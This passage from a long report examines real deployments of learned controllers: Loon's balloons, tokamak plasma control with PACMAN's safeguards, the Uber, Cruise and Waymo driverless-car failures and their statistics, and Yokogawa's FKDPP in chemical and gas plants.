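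The trial was limited in that all its video came from one university server, while commercial services send video from many places close to their viewers. People with Fugu also watched for 5 to 9 per cent longer on average, but the whole difference came from sessions of more than three hours, and Yan and colleagues do not fully understand it. They do cite a similar result for reinforcement learning from a much larger service, Facebook, where a test of a Pensieve-like policy on 30 million streams found no change in stalling beyond statistical noise.

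### Loon's balloons

Loon's balloons had no engines. Each could rise, sink or stay at the same height, and it drifted with the wind there. To stay near the people it served, a balloon had to keep finding winds that blew back towards them. It measured the wind only at its current and recent positions, and forecasts for other heights were often wrong. Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, estimates that a program checking every possible sequence of decisions would have roughly 3⁹⁶⁰ to consider.

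Loon's earlier controller, StationSeeker, used rules that engineers had refined over many years. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) compared it with a learned policy.

The researchers trained the policy on historical records of the world's winds. According to Osprey, in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, they added random noise to these records to represent other plausible winds. This is a form of domain randomisation, applied to the part of the simulator they trusted least. *How to Drive a Balloon* reports that the reward halved with every 100 kilometres the balloon strayed.

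The policy also received the uncertainty of its wind estimates. A statistical method called a Gaussian process combined forecasts with readings from the balloon and its neighbours to estimate the wind at each height and the uncertainty of that estimate, which is small near a recent measurement and grows with distance from it. For example, the best estimate for a height two kilometres above the balloon might be a wind of 5 metres per second towards the target. If the uncertainty is 1 metre per second, the climb is probably worthwhile, but if it is 8, the balloon may use its battery to climb into a wind blowing the other way. A policy that received only the estimate could not distinguish the two cases.

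In July 2019 Loon flew a balloon steered by a learned policy over Peru, near another steered by StationSeeker. The learned policy kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. One pair of balloons proves little, so Loon ran a longer test over the Pacific, at a place where StationSeeker was known to work very well. A newer learned policy steered about three balloons at a time for 39 days, a total of nearly 3,000 flight hours. The balloons had to stay within 50 kilometres of a fixed point. *How to Drive a Balloon* reports that the learned policy stayed within that range 7 per cent more often than StationSeeker and used less power.

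StationSeeker headed straight for the target, often overshot it and had to come back. The learned policy drifted slowly within the 50-kilometre circle, which was all the test required, and saved its power for when the wind carried it out. In one of the team's simulations with difficult winds, it even moved away from the target to reach a calmer area, and so stayed nearer in the long run.

Osprey's results from the Pacific test may not hold elsewhere. Suitable winds last for months at a time near the equator but are less reliable in other places, and disturbances from higher latitudes probably made the task easier during the test. *Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation* (2024) describes wind modelling as an open research question.

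Loon then adopted the learned policy for its normal operations, inside a software layer that kept its commands safe. Candido writes that the change went quickly and improved performance on almost every measure. Alphabet closed Loon in 2021 for commercial reasons. The closure is not evidence against the policy, because better steering alone could not make the business profitable.

In *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025), a planner with the same information about the wind kept simulated balloons within range for up to 24 per cent longer than Loon's learned policy did. The planner used simplified models of the balloon and the wind, and corrected for their errors by replanning often. This result weakens the case that steering a balloon needs reinforcement learning, but the planner has not been tested in real winds and needs more computing during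 the flight. Loon had chosen a learned policy partly because most of its computing is done during training.

### Plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research that holds an extremely hot gas, called a plasma, in a magnetic field. The field has to change constantly to keep the plasma in place, and some plasmas can drift into the wall within milliseconds. Each experiment, or shot, is short and expensive, so a policy cannot learn by trial and error on the machine itself.

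In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that a policy trained entirely in simulation had controlled the magnetic field of the centre's tokamak, TCV. Conventional systems use separate control loops for the plasma's position, current and shape. The policy was a single neural network that controlled all three by setting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It produced plasmas of several shapes, and in one experiment it held two separate plasmas in the machine at once.

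The designers knew that their simulator described some plasma conditions badly, so they ended a training run, or reduced its reward, whenever the policy entered one of these conditions. They also randomly varied some uncertain properties of the plasma. Randomisation prepares a policy for errors of a known kind. Avoidance keeps the policy away from states where nobody knows how large the error is, but it may also exclude the best plasma. It fails if the designers do not know where their simulator is wrong, as the simplified model of the cart illustrates.

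Later controllers on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, leave the fastest magnetic control to conventional software. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes PACMAN, a common framework for these controllers. PACMAN collects measurements, runs the learned models, converts their outputs into requests, such as a certain heating power, and passes these to conventional control programs.

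The five controllers they describe give the learned part different amounts of authority:

| Purpose | Learned part | What decides the action |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma pressure and heat insulation | Policy trained in a simulator | The policy |
| Density and rotation across the plasma | Simplified model of the plasma | MPC |
| Waves driven by fast particles | Detector | A proportional rule |
| Tearing modes, which break up the magnetic field | Forecast | Fixed thresholds |
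| Bursts at the plasma's edge | Forecast | A separate conventional program |

Only the controller for pressure and insulation lets a reinforcement-learning policy set the heating power directly. One network selects one of three others based on the state of the plasma, and the selected network sets the power of the particle beams and microwaves. The networks run in 0.8 milliseconds, and the controller acts every 50 milliseconds. The controller for density and rotation acts every 20 milliseconds, because its planner may take up to 10 milliseconds to find the best action.

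In the other designs, people can understand and adjust the decision rule without retraining anything. For example, when the forecast probability of a tearing mode rises above 10 per cent, the program redirects one microwave source to where the mode would form, and above 20 per cent it redirects a second. A filter smooths the forecast so that one faulty reading doesn't move the equipment. The forecast of edge bursts runs every 2 milliseconds and typically gives about 100 milliseconds' warning, long enough for another program to respond.

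PACMAN has also run the reinforcement-learning controller that Seo and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024, which steers the plasma away from tearing modes. Its training simulator was a neural network fitted to data from earlier experiments. Such a simulator does not need a complete theory of the instability, but it is reliable only for plasmas similar to those in its data.

### Protections outside the networks

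PACMAN's main protections do not depend on a network being right. The software first checks the measurements, such as whether a temperature is above zero and whether a reading is too old. A controller that lacks an essential measurement issues no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, PACMAN carries out neither and informs the operators. It limits every other command to a fixed range. The ordinary control programs below it have their own limits and can reject a request for too much beam power.

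These protections treat doing nothing as the safe choice. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action. If a sensor fails just as a tearing mode is forming, the missing command might have prevented it. They suggest that a future version could shut the plasma down in a controlled way, which would give PACMAN something closer to the verified backup of a Simplex system. PACMAN is also unsuitable for instabilities that develop in less than a millisecond.

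### From experiment to routine use

Successful experiments usually include too few trials to reveal occasional failures. If a controller succeeds in five runs out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. After 100 successes without a failure, the limit is about 3 per cent, still far too high for a power station. Measuring stalls that affected one stream in 25 on Puffer took years of video. Most tokamak experiments provide only a handful of shots. Rothstein and colleagues report how fast their controllers run but not how often they fail.

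Experimenters also choose the conditions under which a controller runs. On DIII-D they can switch it on only for the steady middle part of a shot and use other controllers while the plasma starts up and shuts down. They set the thresholds beforehand and can investigate a failed sensor before the next shot. In routine operation, the controller or the systems around it have to handle all of this without a pause.

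Much of the remaining work has little to do with learning. According to Rothstein and colleagues, most earlier learned controllers for tokamaks were stand-alone demonstrations, and the lack of a shared framework made it hard to go further. One such framework, PACMAN, has now supported nine controllers, which share its checks and limits. But the tool that converts most of the networks into code for the control computer limits each file to about 3 megabytes and uses too much memory when many networks run together.

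Loon had several advantages in making the transition. Its engineers designed the policy as a direct replacement for StationSeeker, so Loon could keep its sensors, communications and operators' procedures. A balloon drifts slowly and gets a new decision every few minutes at most, so one poor choice rarely matters. Flights typically lasted hundreds of days, which gave the company far more evidence than short trials could. A fusion power station would also run for long periods, but losing the plasma even once can damage the machine.

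## Driverless cars, 2018 to 2026

Traffic law supplies part of a driverless car's specification, but following it requires judgement. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) quotes a California rule that drivers approaching someone on a crosswalk must "exercise all due care" and slow down or do whatever else safety requires. Nobody can list everything due care includes, and the faulty driving rewards researchers have published show how hard it is to express as a number.

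Engineers usually divide driving into four parts. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) scan the surroundings. Perception software groups the measurements into objects and classifies them, prediction software forecasts where each object will go, and a planner chooses the car's path and speed. Perception and prediction rely heavily on neural networks, while planning and emergency responses rely more on handwritten rules. In the failures of Uber, Cruise and Waymo, the software applied a seemingly sensible rule to a wrong estimate.

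### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States but cannot regulate companies. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the death of a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber test car hit her at 39 mph, 5.6 seconds after its sensors first detected her.

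Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Such classifiers are normally neural networks trained on labelled examples. The software then used programmed rules to assign the object a likely goal. For instance, it usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

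Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions. It takes at least two positions to calculate a speed, so each change made the woman appear to stand still:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
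| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

None of these predictions showed her crossing the road. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. It trained its test drivers with motorised dummies that crossed this way, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians who did the same. Arizona law also told drivers to take due care around any pedestrian on the road, including one who should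 have given way.

When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, a second rule stopped it from braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms might make the car brake violently. After the pause, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. In that situation, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

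Removing only the pause would have helped little. The car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph when the pause began. Uber limited how hard the car could brake automatically and how quickly that braking could build up. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

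Uber relied on the human driver as the backup, but she was looking down at a television show streaming on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies.

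The fleet's earlier record gave little warning and contained almost no evidence about pedestrians in the road. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit Uber's car, which suggested that other drivers were the problem.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. The revised software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for the possibility that a pedestrian was jaywalking, and no longer paused before emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This result is evidence that Uber fixed these faults,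 but the simulation could not reveal others. The NTSB also asked the federal vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was travelling with no one inside. A pedestrian crossed in front of it against the signal and stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

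Two commissioned reports, which Cruise (2024) released together, describe what happened. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines and disagreed with several of their judgements.

A learned model predicted where people and vehicles would go. It correctly predicted that the woman would leave the Cruise car's lane, so the car kept accelerating towards the crosswalk while she was still in front of it, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph in those 2.6 seconds. The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan then converged, but the planner checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path, so it did not account for a collision in the next lane.

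Judging by Exponent's own figures, the Cruise car could have avoided her if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, although Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to. The car could have avoided her by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, and the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before impact. From 17.6 mph, even moderately hard braking would have stopped the car in about 1.6 seconds. A human driver would probably have reacted too late, as Exponent argues, but slower human reactions are one of the main arguments for automating driving.

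The second movement had a different cause. Programmed rules determined the car's response to a collision, based on what it had hit and where. Because the woman was low on the ground, the lidars could detect only her raised leg, and the software recorded a side impact. The rules required the car to pull over after a side impact of this severity, but to stay put after a frontal one. The car was already in the outside lane, but a map error led the software to treat that position as unacceptable.

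The rules treated the unidentified object as a possible person, but they did not require the car to stay still until the software or a human had established where that person was. Remote staff connected within about five seconds, when the car was already moving. It stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software mistook for a fault. Koopman suspects that complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly.

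In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. NHTSA recorded the defect as the car pulling over when it should have stayed still. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV said one reason was that Cruise had not told it about the dragging.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. The company planned to play the full video without explaining it, but poor internet connections disrupted some of the meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead the regulators. However, it did not interview them, and its clients included Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

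### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, also carries passengers without a driver. In most of the United States, traffic must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo car had broken this rule (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

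Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid impeding buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on. The report does not specify how much of the prediction method was learned.

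The specification already included instructions to wait for the bus and to keep out of its way, but it did not adequately rank them. The conflict had caused no known trouble until the new prediction method made the second instruction apply more often.

Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. But its cars continued to pass school buses illegally. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

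At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The recall had changed the car's priorities, but it could not prevent a human from giving the car false information. Other causes may also predate the faulty release. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, a count that starts months before that release.

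Austin asked Waymo to suspend service while school buses were running, but Waymo refused. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief said that its cars behaved better around school buses than human drivers did and that people in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Over a school year of 36 weeks, that is about 280 a week. Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 a week in the autumn, according to a letter from the school district that NHTSA published. At those rates, Waymo did better only if its cars accounted for more than about one in every 190 encounters with a stopped bus, and the totals don't include that share.

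On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. The problem persisted, but the correction may still have reduced the rate of incidents. Suppose there were 1.5 incidents a week in the nine weeks before the correction, or about 14 in all. If the correction cut that rate by two-thirds, there would still be 18 incidents over the next 36 school weeks.

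Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Citations do not capture every violation; the first one that Waymo traced to the faulty software, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

### How many miles are enough

None of the bus violations that Waymo reported caused a collision, so they would not appear in a comparison of crash rates. A good crash record can also be weak evidence about the rarest and worst crashes.

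Suppose deaths occur at random, at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

e^(−λn)

At 95 per cent confidence, the highest rate compatible with a clean record is the rate at which such a record would have a 5 per cent chance of occurring. That rate is λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

American roads have had about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is no worse, a company would need

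3/(1.26/100,000,000) ≈ 240 million miles

without a death. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 380 million. A safe car can also easily fail the test:

| True death rate | Chance of no deaths in 240 million miles |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
| One-tenth of the human rate | 74% |

The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, which requires the same software and similar roads throughout. If the 3,067 cars in Waymo's recall each drove 150 miles a day, they would take about 17 months to cover the distance. Waymo began replacing the faulty release after only about two months of wide use. Adding up miles from many versions is reasonable if each is at least as safe as the last, but the school-bus fault shows that an update can make one kind of behaviour worse.

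A larger fleet would produce the evidence faster. A fleet of 20,000 cars would drive 240 million miles in about 11 weeks, but a new fault would also affect many more streets before anyone noticed it.

### Waymo's crash record

Crashes with injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers need fewer miles of driving to measure their rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's driverless trips up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities. The peer-reviewed study found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

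For crashes with a suspected serious injury, the reduction was 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 39 to 99 per cent. Even a 39 per cent reduction would be a large improvement. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare, and 56.7 million miles is less than a quarter of the distance needed for the test on deaths. The Independent reported a Waymo spokesperson's later claim of 12 times fewer pedestrian-injury crashes, which is the same 92 per cent reduction.

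The injury rate for human drivers is harder to measure than Waymo's. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but people often don't tell the police about theirs, so the researchers, who worked for Waymo, raised the human injury figures to account for an estimated number of unreported injuries. They also adjusted for where Waymo's cars drove and left out motorways. Any error in these adjustments affects the result. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so the comparison can show whether replacing typical driving would prevent injuries, but it doesn't establish that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

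The errors described in these objections would have to be very large to cancel an 80 or 90 per cent reduction in the common kinds of injury crash. The objections matter more for serious injuries, where the lower end of the interval for the reduction is 39 per cent, and for deaths, where the study covers too few miles to support a conclusion.

How well a Waymo car performed in a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 depends on the benchmark. A child ran into the road near a school, and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph, with more than five times the energy. But the model assumed that the human would have been in the same position at the same speed. A careful driver might already have slowed down, because it was drop-off time and there were other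 children and a crossing guard nearby. Blad reports that NHTSA is investigating how the cars should behave in such places.

After the impact, the car behaved quite differently from Cruise's. It stopped in its lane, and a remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed it to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Stopping is not always the safe choice, though. During a power failure in San Francisco the previous month, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked other traffic, according to Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026).

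### Why Uber and Cruise left and Waymo grew

The Tempe crash stopped Uber's road tests for nine months and led to much tighter restrictions, delaying a project that was already expensive and far from earning revenue. Uber continued the project until December 2020, when it was losing money and cutting costs, and then sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer.

Cruise lost its permits because the DMV judged that its cars were unsafe for public use and that it had misrepresented information about them. Koopman argues that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was probably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).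 GM kept funding the robotaxi business for another year, then stopped in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

What became of the three companies is therefore weak evidence of whose technology was better. No published comparison of crash rates explains why GM stopped funding Cruise while Alphabet kept funding Waymo. Waymo has much stronger evidence of safety than Uber or Cruise ever produced, but it also had an owner willing to fund it long enough to collect that evidence. Alphabet does not fund every project indefinitely, and it closed Loon.

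Waymo could also correct its mistakes more easily. The school-bus violations injured nobody, and because Waymo owned every affected car, it could change the software without waiting for customers to visit a garage. Waymo told NHTSA what had gone wrong and when, although the regulator now doubts that the remedy was adequate.

In October 2026, the press reported that Waymo planned to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. At the start of December its service was still running, and NHTSA had not decided whether the school-bus correction was adequate. NTSB had expected its Austin investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would put its findings in early 2027.

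## Chemical and gas plants, 2022 to 2026

A learned controller has a narrower task in a chemical plant than on a city street, and plant operators can often switch it off and carry on by hand. In early 2022, a reinforcement-learning policy ran two valves on a distillation column for 35 days at a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. By November 2026 Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the policy, was selling the method as a standard part of CENTUM, its main control system. Almost all the published evidence on how well the method works comes from Yokogawa and its customers.

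### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST) developed the Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) algorithm in 2018. They tested it on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) presents this work as a first step towards controlling real plants.

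The process is a demanding test because it has eight sections and recycles some of its materials, so the effects of a change in one section can return to it later. Other researchers have used it too. Hashimoto, Onishi and colleagues, in *Controlling the Production Load of a Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant*, used deep reinforcement learning to control the plant's output. In *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), a policy read seven sensors and chose the setpoint of a single PID controller, whereas FKDPP can set the valves itself.

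The algorithm's name describes its three main ideas. "Factorial" means that it splits the choice of action into parts. If each of ten valves can make five moves, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Choosing each valve's move separately leaves only 50 options to evaluate, although moves that help only in combination become harder to find. "Kernel" means that it judges an unfamiliar situation by its similarity to ones it has already encountered.

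"Dynamic policy programming" limits how much the policy changes at each update. In simplified form, the rule for one valve is

new probability of a move ∝ old probability · e^(η·A)

where A is the algorithm's estimate of how much better the move is than average, and η sets the size of the update. Suppose the policy is equally likely to open or close the valve slightly, and the algorithm now estimates that opening is better by 1. With η = 0.5, the probability of opening rises from 50 to 62 per cent. A method that always switched to the best-looking move would raise it to 100 per cent, even if the estimate was a fluke.

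Takamitsu Matsubara of NAIST credits FKDPP with finding a robust policy in "a limited number of learning trials", but neither he nor Yokogawa gave the number when they announced the Yokkaichi results. Someone also has to tune the algorithm's own settings. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) presents a related method that keeps improving even when those settings are poor.

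Unlike a PID loop, an FKDPP policy can use many sensors to set several valves at once, and an engineer cannot correct an unwanted behavior just by lowering a gain.

### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The column at Yokkaichi separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. It is heated partly by steam, which costs money, and partly by waste heat. The operators wanted pure butadiene, a steady liquid level in the column and as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. These aims conflict, and rain or snow could upset the balance between them by suddenly changing the air temperature.

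In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff recall trying to automate the two valves with the plant's ordinary control system and with advanced process control, which uses a model to choose setpoints for PID loops. Neither worked, so operators set the valves by hand. One employee explains that a human cannot operate two valves at the same time.

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose that opening valve A by one unit raises the liquid level by 1 and the temperature by 0.9, while opening valve B raises the level by 0.9 and the temperature by 1. To raise the level by 1 without changing the temperature, the two movements a and b must satisfy

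a + 0.9·b = 1, 0.9·a + b = 0

The solution is a = 5.3 and b = −4.7. Valve A has to open a long way while valve B closes almost as far. Moving them one at a time would badly disturb the temperature between the two moves.

Such a plant is also hard to control with a model. If cold weather changes both values of 0.9 to 0.95, the same movements raise the level by only 0.76 and the temperature by 0.26. A model error of this kind might explain why advanced process control failed at Yokkaichi, but the companies have not given the details. A policy trained in a simulator with the same wrong numbers would have the same error, so the example is no reason to prefer reinforcement learning to model-predictive control (MPC).

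Yokogawa (2022) and JSR, the company that owned the plant at the time, prepared for the trial in stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information, and FKDPP learned a policy on it.
2. They checked the policy against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred.
3. They ran it on live data. Operators entered its proposed valve positions by hand, and the most experienced of them judged whether its instructions made sense.
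4. They connected it to the valves. The existing interlocks, which block an operation when conditions are unsafe, stayed in place, and staff had a plan for a malfunction of the AI.

The second stage cannot show how the column would have responded to the policy, because the records contain only the column's response to the operators. The third stage shows much of this, because the policy's choices reach the plant, though a person can still refuse them.

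The policy then controlled the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reported that the product met its standards and that basically no human intervention was necessary. However, one employee received several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They evidently left it on, and staff later said that they had learned from watching it.

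### The 40 per cent saving

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for most of a year, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 degrees. In April 2022 JSR sold its synthetic-rubber business, including the plant, to ENEOS Corporation, which formed ENEOS Materials to run it. In March 2023 ENEOS Materials formally adopted FKDPP for routine use. Yokogawa (2023) reported that FKDPP had cut steam consumption by 40 per cent compared with manual control.

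According to a footnote in the announcement, this figure covers only the steam that the plant had used to maintain the liquid level. If that was a third of the column's steam, for example, the saving for the whole column would be about 13 per cent.

The comparison also does not separate the benefit of learning from that of automation. A controller that moved both valves together and always used waste heat first might have saved much of the same steam without learning. The most useful comparison would be with a well-tuned MPC controller that had the same valves, sensors and targets. The plant could alternate the two controllers, as Luo and colleagues did in commercial buildings, and compare the steam used per tonne of butadiene in similar weather. The staff badly wanted automation to work, so their failed attempts are some evidence for FKDPP. But the companies have not reported how much effort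 went into those attempts or how close they came to succeeding.

Another reported benefit was that the same policy could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. However, Yokogawa's later account describes a new version, with "even higher stability", that engineers had revised using data from the first 35 days and that started in April 2022. Both accounts can be true if the old version would still have worked and the engineers replaced it anyway. In that case, most of the year's results come from the new version and show little about how well the old one tolerated the modifications.

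Staff at the plant have accepted the controller. They report that it works within 5 per cent of the target level, and they hope to reduce this to 2 per cent. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, part of its 2026 coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, recommends the project as a practical blueprint for other companies.

### Several agents at a gas plant

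The next large deployment was at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Raw natural gas contains acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. The plant removes them with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam to drive off the acid gases so it can be reused. Using more amine cleans the gas more thoroughly but takes more steam and more power for pumping.

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling this process. Engineers checked the simulator-trained agents before connecting them to CENTUM, then handed over the process in three phases, a section at a time. This caution makes sense because each agent changes the conditions that the others have to deal with. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the plant's interlocks stayed intact.

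Yokogawa reported initial reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam use and about 5 per cent in power use, with far less manual intervention, and said that a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement does not identify the controller or period used for comparison. The period matters because the steam needed is roughly proportional to the acid gas removed. If the acid content of the raw gas fell from 10 to 9 per cent, steam use would fall by about a tenth under any controller. Some of the saving might also come from steadier operation closer to the purity limit, which a good MPC controller can provide too.

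Engineer Live claims that FKDPP needs no predefined model and copes with unfamiliar conditions better than MPC or PID control, but gives no data. The agents don't use a model while they run, but engineers had to build a detailed one to train them. Yokogawa makes a weaker claim in its own definition, that such a controller can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

Independent research provides limited evidence about FKDPP. *Benchmark study of reinforcement learning in controlling and optimizing batch processes* (Zhu, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) compared other reinforcement-learning methods with MPC on a simulated bioreactor and a simulated industrial process. Reinforcement learning controlled them about as well as MPC and needed less computing during operation. If the same holds for FKDPP, which the study did not test, its advantage over a good MPC controller would lie more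 in cost and convenience than in steam savings.

Yokogawa also chooses which projects to announce, so these two successes do not give a success rate.

Some chemical companies do not want AI to control their plants. Alliancy's *Arkema, Lesaffre et Technip Energies misent sur la donnée* reports that in October 2026 a technical director at Arkema, a French company with 155 sites, said it used AI only for recommendations and left the final decision to people. Arkema uses AI to detect early signs of trouble and explore hypothetical scenarios. This is closer to what Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa called "problem analysis AI" than to AI that controls a plant. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), he said problem analysis AI made up the vast majority of AI in industry.

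### From special project to standard function

Yokogawa brought FKDPP to market gradually. It first sold FKDPP as software for a small industrial controller, with optional consulting and training (Yokogawa, 2023). When it released a new generation of CENTUM in June 2025, it cited the chemical plant as proof that FKDPP and CENTUM could work together (Yokogawa, 2025). CENTUM R7.02 went on sale on 19 November 2026 with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026).

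AI agents write the French news site Le Fil IA, and no person checks its articles before publication. Its *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that, in the new version, the learned policy runs as a block inside the controller that already runs the plant's ordinary loops. Operators follow it on their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. A separate function estimates quantities such as product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975.

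The new version removes much of the work of connecting a policy to a plant, but someone still has to build the simulator, design the reward and check the result. At Yokkaichi, Yokogawa's specialists did much of this work and discussed the plant's data with its staff every day. ASEA's self-tuner ran into difficulty in the 1980s when ordinary sales and commissioning staff took over from specialists, and FKDPP now faces the same change.

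### Policies that keep learning

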